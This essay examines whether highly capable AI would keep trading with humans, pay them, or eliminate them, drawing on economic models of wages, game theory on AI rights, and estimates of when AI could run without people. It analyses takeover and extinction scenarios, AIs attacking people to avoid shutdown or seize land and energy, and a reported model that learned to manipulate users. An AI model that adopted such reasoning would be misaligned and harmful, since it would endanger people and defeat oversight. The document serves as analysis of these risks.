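The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think that people are domesticating AI, rather than the reverse. In *The Selfish Machine?*, they respond to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argued that natural selection would give AIs drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Natural selection tends to make creatures selfish because those that put themselves first leave more offspring. But developers and customers decide which AIs get copied, and they keep the ones that are helpful and safe, just as early farmers bred from the calmest cattle.

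This is a good objection to the idea that AIs must become selfish because animals did. It does not answer the argument, which doesn't depend on evolution, that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to protect itself. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) says this second argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. That is fair, but it leaves the question open.

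The analogy has another weakness. Breeders select for traits they can see, which worked for farmers who wanted calm cattle because a cow cannot pretend to be calm for years to improve its prospects. Users who reward a chatbot for seeming helpful may get one that is helpful or one that is good at seeming so. Williams and colleagues found that training could produce a model that was honest with most people and manipulated the rest.

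Domestication can also be mutual. People bred dogs for company and then arranged parts of their lives around them. People could likewise select AIs for being agreeable, and those AIs could gradually make people less used to disagreement.

Boudry and Friederich make an exception for AIs that reproduce without supervision. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry distinguishes breeding, where humans decide which AIs get copied, from ferality, where the AIs spread on their own. *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, a popular version of the argument published by Human Progress, likewise advises against creating AIs that evolve in uncontrolled, competitive environments. Software that copied itself from one computer to another would face natural selection, as wild animals do, and the copies best at avoiding deletion would spread.

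Each company decides which of its models to keep, but competition for users limits its choices. If the most engaging chatbots win that competition, the industry is selecting for engagement, even if no single developer would have chosen it.

Current evidence shows that AI systems influence people a great deal, but hardly any of it suggests that they steer people towards the systems' own goals. In most of these cases, researchers and developers chose the goals, and users often asked for what they got. The closest case is the model that learned to manipulate simulated users, but its only goal was to get a thumbs up. However, most of this research could not have detected steering, because the AI had nothing to gain from the outcome. A better test would be to tell a model that a user's decision will determine whether its developer replaces it, and see whether its advice changes.

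## 2023 to 2024: whether AIs would trade with people

An AI could get people to do what it wants by persuading them or by paying them. If it bought work from people, it would have a reason to keep them alive as long as they had something to sell. People who can turn down an offer also keep some control over their lives. A common reply is that a highly capable AI would not trade with people, just as people don't trade with ants.

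### What ants could sell

In *We don't trade with ants* (2023), Katja Grace asks why people don't. The usual explanation is that people are powerful enough to take anything ants have. Grace thinks this is mostly wrong, because the most valuable thing ants could offer is their work, which nobody can take by force. Ants could clean the inside of pipes, look for leaks behind walls and dig tunnels under gardens. They could also leave people's kitchens when asked, which would save both people and ants a lot of trouble.

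Grace estimates what it would cost to pay ants to clean the floor of a small cafeteria. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a million ants eat 2 kilograms, which would cost about $3 in sugar. She allows $5, since the ants might want more than bare subsistence. A colony of meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram carcass in about three weeks, or roughly 70 grams a day, and she guesses that a small cafeteria drops less than 50 grams of crumbs a day. So a colony could keep the floor clean for about $5 a day, while light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour in the United States. These are rough guesses, but even at five times the price, the ants would cost less than an hour of human cleaning.

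According to Grace, the deal doesn't happen because people can't communicate their wishes to ants or promise them anything in return. Ants might also be unable to keep an agreement even briefly. Both sides would gain if people could convey one simple message, that the ants would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house. An AI could talk to people, so this obstacle wouldn't apply.

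The example shows that a huge difference in power doesn't rule out trade. But ants would be worth hiring because people can't build machines that small that work as cheaply. Humans might have no such advantage over an AI, and Grace concedes that they will eventually be less useful to AI systems than talking ants would be to us. She adds that this need not coincide with AI becoming very powerful, so people might keep some niche uses for a while.

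### Better partners and cheaper beef

Nate Soares replied later in 2023 that a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. He compared people to cows, which humans keep partly because they don't yet know how to turn the same materials into something more useful. If laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply enough, the number of cows could fall as steeply as the number of horses did.

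To replace people, an AI would need only a substitute that runs on less energy, such as a machine that could do a person's job on 10 watts. It wouldn't need anyone's atoms in particular, since there are plenty elsewhere.

Soares and Grace could both be right about different periods. If AIs could overpower people years before they could replace them, they would have a reason to pay for human work in the meantime. But Soares also argues that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. An AI might therefore want to get rid of people even while they were useful. It could instead pay them not to build a rival, as people might pay ants to leave the kitchen, but it would have to check that they kept their promise, and taking control of the chip factories might be easier.

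### The bees' mistake

The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez takes a more optimistic view in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, an essay entered in a 2023 contest, arguing that powerful agents with different goals usually settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference. In Ethiopia, for example, gelada monkeys let wolves wander among their young. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away and find rodents more easily near the monkeys. Swimmers mostly avoid jellyfish rather than trying to exterminate them, and hardly anyone thinks about plankton.

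In the essay, a group of intellectual bees in 10,000 BC worries about humans' growing abilities. The bees would be right that humans posed some risk, but they would overestimate it, because humans came to value bees for pollinating crops. An AI might likewise discover that people are useful in ways that are hard to replace.

Beekeepers look after honeybees, but the rusty patched bumblebee, which also pollinates crops, has been on the United States endangered species list since 2017. Farmers who can rent honeybee hives have less need of wild bees, much as people with cattle had less need of the aurochs. A count of today's peaceful relationships between humans and other species also omits the species that humans have wiped out, and it includes many, such as plankton, that live in places people have had little use for.

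Brennan-Marquez's main argument is that an AI's greater abilities don't by themselves make catastrophe more likely, because they would make it easier to avoid people or cooperate with them as well as to kill them. However, killing people would be a one-time effort, while avoiding them would mean leaving them land and energy for as long as they existed. An AI that planned centuries ahead would therefore have a reason to prefer killing them, unless it had little use for those resources.

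Some AIs might want very little. Brennan-Marquez suggests that an AI devoted to mastering the game of Go exhaustively would hardly affect human life. This is a poor example, because Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An AI that wanted to master all of them could use any amount of computing power.

### How comparative advantage works

Ants and bees can do some things more efficiently than people can. Trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, a principle that economists call comparative advantage and that David Ricardo made famous in 1817. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in MIRI's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, where he argues that the principle won't save anyone. In his example, two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

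| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Hours to make 30 of each alone | 26 | 50 |
| Hours worked if they trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is better at making both hotdogs and buns, but its lead is bigger in buns. In the time each country takes to make 10 hotdogs, Freedonia could make 22.5 buns and Sylvania only 15, so Sylvania gives up fewer buns for each hotdog it makes. Suppose Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hotdogs. Each then has 30 of both, and compared with making everything itself, Freedonia has saved an hour of work and Sylvania five.

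The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argued that people could keep good jobs for the same reason even if AI became better at all of them. In his example, a certain amount of computing power could provide either a one-hour doctor's appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth only $200. Hiring the human still makes sense, because using the AI as a doctor would give up $2,000 of engineering.

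The argument depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people. Smith suggests computing power, which people don't need to work. But people and computers both need energy. Suppose the energy used to keep the doctor alive for that hour could instead run a second computer, which would do another $2,000 of engineering. Keeping the doctor would then mean giving up $2,000 to get $200. Smith accepts that if chips were cheap enough for energy to be the main limit, starving people to run more AI could make economic sense.

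Smith doesn't expect this to happen, partly because chip factories keep getting more expensive for reasons that have little to do with energy. He also expects governments to step in before large numbers of people starve. In a 2026 repost of the essay, he complained that many readers thought he was promising good jobs whatever happened. He said the essay could be read as advocating limits on data centres, so that AI never uses too much of the land and energy people need.

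Smith assumed that people would own the AIs and receive the profits. That is reasonable while people still run the economy, but after a takeover they would own only what the AIs let them keep, and no human government could set limits.

### Trade against seizure

Ricardo's theorem compares trading with leaving each other alone. It doesn't show that either side would do better by trading than by robbing the other. In the hotdog example, Freedonia saves one hour by trading. If it could save two hours by taking Sylvania's land, it would be better off taking the land, provided that this took less than an hour of work.

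Yudkowsky gives the example of Native Americans, who could offer Europeans their work. He writes, "Their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on." The two sides did trade. Colonists bought huge quantities of furs and deerskins, and Massachusetts for a time accepted wampum, or shell beads, as legal money. But trade didn't stop settlers from taking most of the land. The Cherokee traded with colonists for generations, and in 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their territory. The federal government still drove most of them out in 1838, and by a common estimate about 4,000 died.

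The weaker party might also earn too little to cover its upkeep. As long as Sylvania has its own land and energy, the option to trade can't make it worse off, because it can always refuse and make its own hotdogs. People who have neither must buy food, and an AI that wanted farmland for something else could push the price of food above anything they could earn, leaving them in the position of working horses after tractors replaced them.

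Even a seller who has something valuable may not get much for it. Yudkowsky compares buying sunlight from a superintelligence to selling the billionaire Bernard Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77. Arnault would pay that only if he got more than $77 worth of enjoyment from the cookie and couldn't buy one for less elsewhere.

For an AI that doesn't care about people, trade is the better choice as long as

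gains from future trade > what it could seize − cost of seizing it.

People can improve their chances by giving an AI more to lose from seizing what they have. One way is to have enforceable property rights, so that an AI that stole from people would lose its own assets or be punished. This requires somebody strong enough to enforce the rules, which the Cherokee lacked even after winning their case. Another way is to be able to do serious damage in a fight. But that threat would give an AI a reason to remove it as well as a reason to bargain, and the AI's ability to remove it would probably grow.

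Several AIs of similar strength might enforce the rules on each other. If each worried about being robbed next, they could all want a general rule against theft, which might protect people too. But they could also agree on a rule that covered only themselves. In 1884 and 1885 the European powers met in Berlin to agree how to claim territory in Africa without fighting each other, and they invited no Africans. People would be safer if some of the AIs depended on them, or if robbing them would upset the balance of power between the AIs.

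Even if AIs kept trading with people, trade would protect some people more than others. People who owned land or had rare skills could do very well, but those with nothing to sell would depend on someone else to support them.

### Legal rights for AIs

If trade depends on enforceable rights, AIs may need some too. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a law review article first circulated in 2024, proposes letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. At present an AI cannot hold anyone to a bargain, and its owner can delete it, retrain it or take whatever it earns.

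Salib and Goldstein use game theory to argue that this arrangement encourages both sides to attack. An attack by people includes switching a misaligned AI off for good or changing its goals, and an attack by an AI is an attempt to disempower or destroy people permanently. The numbers in their game are only illustrative.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
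| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by keeping the peace. Attacking is better for them in both cases, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though peace would have given them 3,000 each.

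Threatening to punish the AIs wouldn't help, because they already expect people to switch them off. A right not to be shut down needlessly might help a little. In one version of the model, people still make the AIs work for them but treat them better, so the AIs get 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AIs then prefer obeying to fighting, and humans prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone. But the peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up more than 1,000 to stop the AIs from rebelling, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. But if people did leave them alone, the AIs would attack.

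Contracts do better because they create new value for both sides to share. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes, and a court could enforce the deal. A court couldn't enforce a promise not to wipe out the other side, because the attack might leave no courts. But in the model, each small exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking at the start. Owning property would also give AIs something to lose, so fines could deter them.

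The argument is ingenious, but the peace it produces is less secure than it looks. If one side expects the other to attack, it still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so war remains a stable outcome. If future trade is worth 6,000 to each side, an AI that thought people were more than 50% likely to attack would do better to attack too. The rights would work only if both sides trusted each other to respect them.

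The AI must also be very patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out the possibility that agents value later gains less than earlier ones, and write that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. But if an AI valued each exchange 1% less than the one before, an endless series would be worth only 3 ÷ 0.01, or 300. For trade to beat an attack worth 5,000, the AI would have to discount each exchange by less than 0.06%. An AI could realistically be that patient if exchanges happened every few minutes. The chance that people will shut an AI down between exchanges has much the same effect as impatience. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) includes a possible shutdown in its model of when a self-interested AI would seize power.

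Soares's argument about better trading partners creates a bigger problem for the model. The game ends when someone attacks, and the winner gets 5,000 and nothing more. But a victorious AI could keep producing things, and if it could build replacements for people, it could also gain from working with those replacements.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade discourages violence between humans. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases neither side could build a replacement for the other that would do the same work for less money.

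Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to moderately powerful AIs, which would have some chance of winning a conflict with people but would risk a lot by starting one. They accept that an AI that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from attacking them. They also think comparative advantage could keep people valuable to AIs long after AIs surpassed them at every task. That would give AIs a reason to keep trading, but people's work might not earn them enough to live on.

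## 2025: what human work is worth when computers can copy it

What people could earn from a highly capable AI would depend on how much it cost to have a machine do the same work. Humans would probably make inefficient processing units, which is why many people assume machines would easily outcompete them, but the inefficiency would not come from their brains wasting energy.

### A brain and a 2026 chip

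A human brain runs on about 20 watts and a whole body on about 100. Counting everything, including heating, transport and factories, the average person worldwide uses about 2,400 watts and the average American about 9,000.

Rubin is the newest AI chip on sale from NVIDIA, the leading manufacturer. It draws 1,800 to 2,300 watts, according to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026). By NVIDIA's figures, a 100-megawatt data centre holds 40,000 of them, or 2,500 watts per chip including cooling and other equipment. At full speed, one chip does 1.75 × 10¹⁶ operations (additions or multiplications) a second on 8-bit numbers. It is twice as fast on 4-bit numbers and about a quarter as fast on 16-bit ones.

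Nobody knows how many operations a second it would take to match a brain. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* and found estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ plausible. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and saw less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹. The table applies his range to a Rubin chip doing 8-bit arithmetic.

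| Operations a second to match a brain | Brains one chip could match | Chip power per brain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 1,750 | 1.4 watts |
| 10¹⁵ | 17.5 | 143 watts |
| 10¹⁷ | about a sixth of one | 14,300 watts |

On the low estimate, the chip is much more efficient than the brain. On the middle estimate, it needs seven times as much power as a brain and slightly more than a whole body, but less than a person if we count the 2,400 watts of a modern life. On the high estimate, the brain is about 700 times more efficient than the chip.

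These figures partly overstate what the chip can do, since chips rarely reach full speed and also need enough memory. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation whose connections would have taken 10,000 terabytes to store, while a Rubin chip has about 0.3 terabytes of its fastest memory. On the other hand, a machine doesn't need to match a whole brain to do one job, as a pocket calculator shows. Chips also keep getting faster, while brains do not. Rubin does roughly twice as much 8-bit arithmetic per watt as NVIDIA's previous generation.

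### Why people would still make poor processors

People spend most of their lives not working. Someone who lives to 80 and works 2,000 hours a year between the ages of 20 and 65 works 90,000 hours out of about 700,000. Their body needs 100 watts all their life, or about 780 watt-hours for each hour of work, more than five times what the chip needs on the middle estimate. An AI could demand longer hours, but people would still have to grow up and sleep.

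They are also slow to produce anything. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people take in about a billion bits a second through their senses but act at only about 10 bits a second, whether typing or solving a Rubik's cube.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended AI's electricity use in February 2026 by pointing out that training a human takes 20 years and all the food they eat in that time. He said trained AI models had probably matched people in energy efficiency when answering a question (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). In 2025 Altman had put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, which a brain uses in about a minute and a whole body in 12 seconds. An average query therefore uses less energy than the brain of someone who takes ten minutes to answer the same question, though long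 or complicated queries use much more than the average.

Altman's point about training is weaker than it sounds if it concerns only one person. The food a person eats in 20 years contains about 17.5 megawatt-hours of energy. Running a 100-megawatt data centre for three months to train an AI would use as much energy as feeding 12,500 people until they were 20. But each of those people would have to learn accountancy separately, while a developer can copy a trained AI onto as many chips as it has.

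In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton explains why brains can't be copied in this way. What a brain has learned depends on that brain's quirks and dies with it. It can pass knowledge on only by teaching, which Hinton calls slow and painful. Thousands of identical digital models can each be trained on different data and then share what they have learned by averaging their settings. A company can also switch its chips from preparing tax returns to designing drugs overnight, which it can't do with its employees because they have to be taught the new work.

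### People as batteries

In the film *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep people in pods and use them to generate electricity, while a simulation occupies their minds. This couldn't work, because a body's roughly 100 watts of heat all comes from its food, and even a perfect engine running between a body at 37°C and air at 20°C could turn only about 5% of that heat, or 5 watts, into electricity. A power station that burned the food could convert about a third of its energy. A character in the film adds that the machines also have a form of fusion, so they would hardly need people for power.

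In Neil Gaiman's short story "Goliath", written to promote the film, the machines use human brains as processors. That makes more sense, since a brain may do a lot of computing on 20 watts. But the machines would need a way to give the brains useful work and get the results out. In the film, people spend their days in simulated offices, which the machines also have to compute.

### How Restrepo's model sets wages

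Energy is only part of what makes a worker worth hiring. It also matters what else the machines could be doing. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages after the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). By this he means knowing how to do every kind of economically valuable work with computers. His model starts from a simple equation:

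X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω)

Here ω is a kind of work, such as ploughing or tax advice, and X is how much of it gets done. L is the amount people do. Q is the amount of computation, or compute, devoted to it, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. If α is 5 for tax advice, then ten advisers and 20 units of compute do as much as 14 advisers.

Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work and that the total supply of compute keeps growing without limit. For physical work, compute includes the energy to run the machines. He accepts that replacing a therapist's human touch might take an enormous amount of compute, but treats this as a high α rather than an impossibility. His figure for the world's current capacity, 10²¹ operations a second, is already out of date, because a single 100-megawatt data centre full of Rubin chips would supply 70% of that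 in 8-bit arithmetic.

The model divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is anything the economy can't keep growing without, such as producing energy, moving goods or doing science. Supplementary work is anything that could stay the same size while the economy grew. It may include crafts, hospitality and, Restrepo suggests, academic economics.

In the model, AI eventually automates all bottleneck work. If people alone did some of it, their part would stay fixed and hold the economy back while everything else grew with the supply of compute. A large enough party does better to make some of everything, so comparative advantage does not require AIs and people to specialise in different jobs. In *We Wont Be Missed*, his slides for the chapter, Restrepo asks what good a world with plenty of bread and no wine would be.

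People can still work alongside the machines, and competition pushes their wage towards

W(s) = A × CEU(s)

W(s) is the wage of someone with skill s, and A is the value of what one extra unit of compute can produce. CEU(s), short for compute-equivalent units, is the largest α among the jobs this person can do.

Suppose an extra hour on a chip produces $4 of output, so A is $4. An accountant can prepare accounts or negotiate with tax inspectors. Replacing an hour of her work would take two chip-hours for the accounts and ten for the negotiating. She negotiates, because that saves more compute, and earns 10 × $4 = $40 an hour. Firms would use chips if she asked for more, and if one firm offered her less, another would gain by outbidding it.

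Suppose an economy has ten such accountants and 900 chips. Together they produce what 1,000 chips would, worth $4,000 an hour, of which the accountants earn $400, or 10%. If the number of chips rises to 99,900, output rises to $400,000 an hour, but the accountants still earn $400, which is now 0.1%. In the model, labour's share of income therefore tends to zero although wages do not, and the owners of the chips get nearly everything else.

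Wages can still change if A or α does. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted in June 2026 that an older NVIDIA chip, the H100, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, because better models made its computing time more valuable. In the example, such an increase in value would raise A and the accountant's wage. But better software also lowers α. If negotiating took three chip-hours instead of ten, her wage would fall to $12 unless A rose.

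People who do supplementary work earn less than the cost of the compute that could replace them, since otherwise someone would automate the work. Restrepo calls it an intriguing possibility that much of today's work may never be automated. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, overstates this by presenting the survival of most human jobs as Restrepo's conclusion. Even if much of today's work were never automated, wages for it would not grow with the economy.

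### Why average wages rise in the model

Restrepo nevertheless finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. Suppose a cross-section of 1,000 workers moved to a zone without AGI and went back to their old way of working, producing, say, $50 million a year. If they had been adding less than that to the AGI economy, the move would raise total output. But Restrepo assumes perfectly competitive markets, which already maximize output, so the workers must have been adding at least $50 million. Competitive firms pay people what they add, so their wages must total at least that much.

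This result applies to the total, but some workers could lose badly. If computing power is the main limit on automation, people move gradually out of automated jobs. If the limit is a missing algorithm, its discovery can suddenly cut a whole profession's pay.

The argument also requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce resources. Workers can leave for the zone without AGI only if they can take everything they need with them. If they also need land and energy, they have to outbid the data centres for them, and their old way of working might not earn enough to pay the rent.

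Restrepo acknowledges this but thinks the danger is limited, because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that even if it didn't, the total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor." That helps people who own land, but renters could still find that their wages buy less because their rent has gone up.

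### When wages don't cover upkeep

People can live on their wages only if

wage ≥ energy needed × price of energy + land needed × price of land.

Energy here includes whatever it takes to make food and other necessities. Suppose the accountant earns $80,000 a year and needs $30,000 to live. AIs then bid up the price of land and energy until she needs $120,000. Her wage might also rise, because the chips that could replace her need energy too. But a Rubin chip uses only about $1,750 of electricity a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, a small fraction of its price. If her wage rose only to $100,000, she would earn more than before but could no longer afford to live on it.

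If automated factories made chips very cheap, land and energy would account for more of the cost of computing. Whether people could earn enough to live on would then depend on whether they needed more land and energy than computers doing the same work. Feeding one person takes about 2,000 square metres of cropland. Solar panels on the same land might supply 10 kilowatts on average, enough for four Rubin chips. On Carlsmith's middle estimate, these chips could match 70 brains working day and night. On his high estimate, they would match only 0.7 of a brain, but would still do more than a person who works for an eighth of their life. If matching a brain's work took 10¹⁸ operations a second, the top of the range Restrepo uses, the chips would do less than that person, and the land would be more productive as a farm.

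In a lecture, *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek says that for most of history, land was scarce and people were easy to replace. The Industrial Revolution made human labour the scarce resource, and AI could reverse this by making labour easy to reproduce.

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) uses a standard economic model to show how computers that can copy human work could lower wages. For example, suppose land has a weight of 0.1 in production, and labour and equipment share the other 0.9. If AIs multiplied the labour and equipment a thousandfold on the same land, output would rise only about 500-fold. Each additional worker, human or machine, would then add about half as much output as before, so wages would fall by about half.

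Better technology could make up for this, and Barnett expects it to do so for many years. He argues that it can't do so forever, because even 1% annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because people starved and the survivors' labour became more valuable. With AIs doing the same work, the lower limit on wages would be the cost of running an AI. Much the same happened to horses once tractors could replace them. Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below human subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

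The economist Phil Trammell agrees that wages fall if machines can perfectly replace people and natural resources are scarce enough. But he thinks the effect is weak today, because only a small share of income goes to the owners of natural resources. Without that scarcity, a robot that runs on a kilowatt-hour of electricity wouldn't necessarily drive wages down to the present price of a kilowatt-hour, because electricity would become more valuable once it could do a person's work.

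Trammell's more worrying result holds even without a shortage of land. If investors could earn more from machines that work alone than from tools for human workers, they would stop buying the tools, and the workers would produce less and earn less.

This disagreement is partly about timing. Trammell's evidence is about an economy in which people still do most of the work and land is cheap relative to wages. Barnett's argument is strongest much later, when AIs have filled most of the available land. It could apply sooner if machine industry expanded very quickly. Governments could delay those conditions by limiting the land and energy that data centres use, as *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* suggests.

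### Criticisms and later evidence

In *Discussion*, the formal response to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain. Restrepo compares an economy with AGI to one without any computers, but workers today already live with partial automation, and the rest of the transition could still make them worse off. Thompson and colleagues also point out that scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth, so Restrepo's results would hold only if AI replaced the use of materials, space and energy as well as labour. And if the owners of AI became rich enough to dominate politics, they might not pay workers what their work was worth.

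These objections are serious because each undermines an assumption that Restrepo needs for his reassuring result. One of Thompson and colleagues' doubts about the pace of progress has held up less well. They cited a best AI score of 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, as a sign that some abilities might take vastly more compute, but the best models have since passed the average human score of 62%. They also warned that growth in computing power might slow as chip-making nears physical limits, in which case people could remain the cheaper option for many jobs for a long time.

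Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, found that wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. They estimate that the falling share accounted for 16% of the growth in real US wages between 1954 and 2019, and that more automation should raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied. But they assume that doubling labour and capital doubles output, which would not happen if land were scarce. In their model, once labour's share falls past a certain point, further falls also lower wages unless capital per worker grows enough to offset them.

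Restrepo's equation may also overstate the value of human work, since in it firms can add human work to machine work without friction. In their June 2026 conversation, Patel suggested to Trammell and the economist Alex Imas that future production might rely on AIs that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in forms people can't read. Trammell agreed that a person doing one step could slow production or lower the quality of the whole product. In that case, firms might not want human workers even if they worked for free.

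Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, thinks people may keep jobs in which customers value the human presence itself. He described an experiment in which people paid much more for a unique art print if they thought a person, rather than an AI, had made it. Some patients may always want a human doctor to give them bad news, whereas customers never needed a horse to make their deliveries. Such work could support a lot of people as long as other people had money to spend on it. Imas saw no reason to expect an AI with interests of its own to share this preference for humans.

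Barnett points out that people don't have to live on wages. Even if nobody would pay for their work, they could live very well on dividends, state benefits or charity, at least until a takeover.

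## 2025 to 2026: how far AI still depends on people

People can be needed even when their wages are low. Farm workers have often earned very little in societies that would have starved without them. Similarly, an AI that relied on people for its electricity would have a reason to keep some of them, even if it paid them very little.

Geoffrey Hinton suggested in May 2023, just after announcing that he had left Google, that this protection might be temporary. He told a conference that AI might "keep us around for a while to keep the power stations running", but maybe not after that, according to Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Butler had made a similar point in 1863, when he wrote that machines would need people only until they could reproduce. Forecasts of when machines will be able to do without people now range from a few years to never.

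### What machines would have to do for themselves

In *Self-sufficient AI*, a January 2026 post, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR proposed counting a population of AIs as self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

To keep running without people, the AIs would first need robots to operate and repair the power stations, the grid, and the buildings that house the chips. For a while, they could then multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. To grow further, they would need to mine raw materials, turn them into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. The robots would wear out, so other robots would have to build their replacements.

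Each of these jobs depends on many others. Most of the very pure quartz used in chipmaking comes from mines around one town in North Carolina, and a hurricane shut those mines in 2024. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all of the most advanced machines for printing chips, each with more than 100,000 parts. Without people, AIs would have to make those parts themselves or invent a way to make chips that didn't require them.

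Cotra's test concerns what machines are doing as well as what they could do. Suppose an AI knew how to run power stations but people still ran all of them. If everyone died, the power might fail before the AI could build any robots. Cotra doesn't expect this gap to last more than a couple of years, because chipmakers and AI companies would make more money by automating as soon as they could.

Machines could also become able to survive without people long before people stopped being useful to them. In her newsletter, *Planned Obsolescence*, Cotra measures an industry's dependence on people by how much output would fall if everyone stopped working in it. Farm output would still fall by 100%, because tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle. Once machines could produce anything by themselves, the loss would be less than 100%, and it would shrink as they improved. Eventually output might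 rise if people left, as has already happened in chess, where a human partner can only hold a computer back. At that point, Cotra writes, people's help would not be worth the trouble of dealing with them or the cost of their food.

An AI might therefore be able to survive without people for years while still losing a lot by killing them. If it cared only about output, it would probably wait, but it might accept the loss if it thought people were about to switch it off.

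### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, published a study of whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, disease or climate change.

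They concluded that firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But a combination of engineered diseases could probably come close to killing everyone if the AI also found a way to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred million tonnes of certain greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

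The team found that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep running without people. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the last requirement as surviving "without human maintainers". Vermeer explains that killing the survivors would take further action after society had started to collapse, when nobody would be maintaining the AI.

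This is a good reason to think an AI that still depended on people could not hunt down the last of them. The greenhouse gases may be an exception, since they stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years and would keep heating the planet after the AI stopped working. The requirement does much less to rule out mass killing, because an AI could let billions of people die and keep the ones who ran its power stations.

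An AI might not need very many people. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AIs running. Fifty million would be about 0.6% of the world's population. Those workers would need farmers, doctors and teachers, so the total might be several times higher, but the AI still wouldn't need most people now alive.

### When AI might stop needing people

Cotra thinks AIs could become self-sufficient within five years and are more likely than not to do so within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20% chance that it will never happen. The two debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation published by the magazine *Asterisk*.

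Lee's main argument is that machines in the physical world spread slowly even when they work. Six years earlier, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still rare in most places. Driverless taxis also work, but they will take years to replace most human-driven taxis.

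Lee also thinks today's humanoid robots are much worse than human bodies. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery, and need repairs after a few days, whereas a person can work for decades and heal from cuts. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the necessary abilities to hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable robots.

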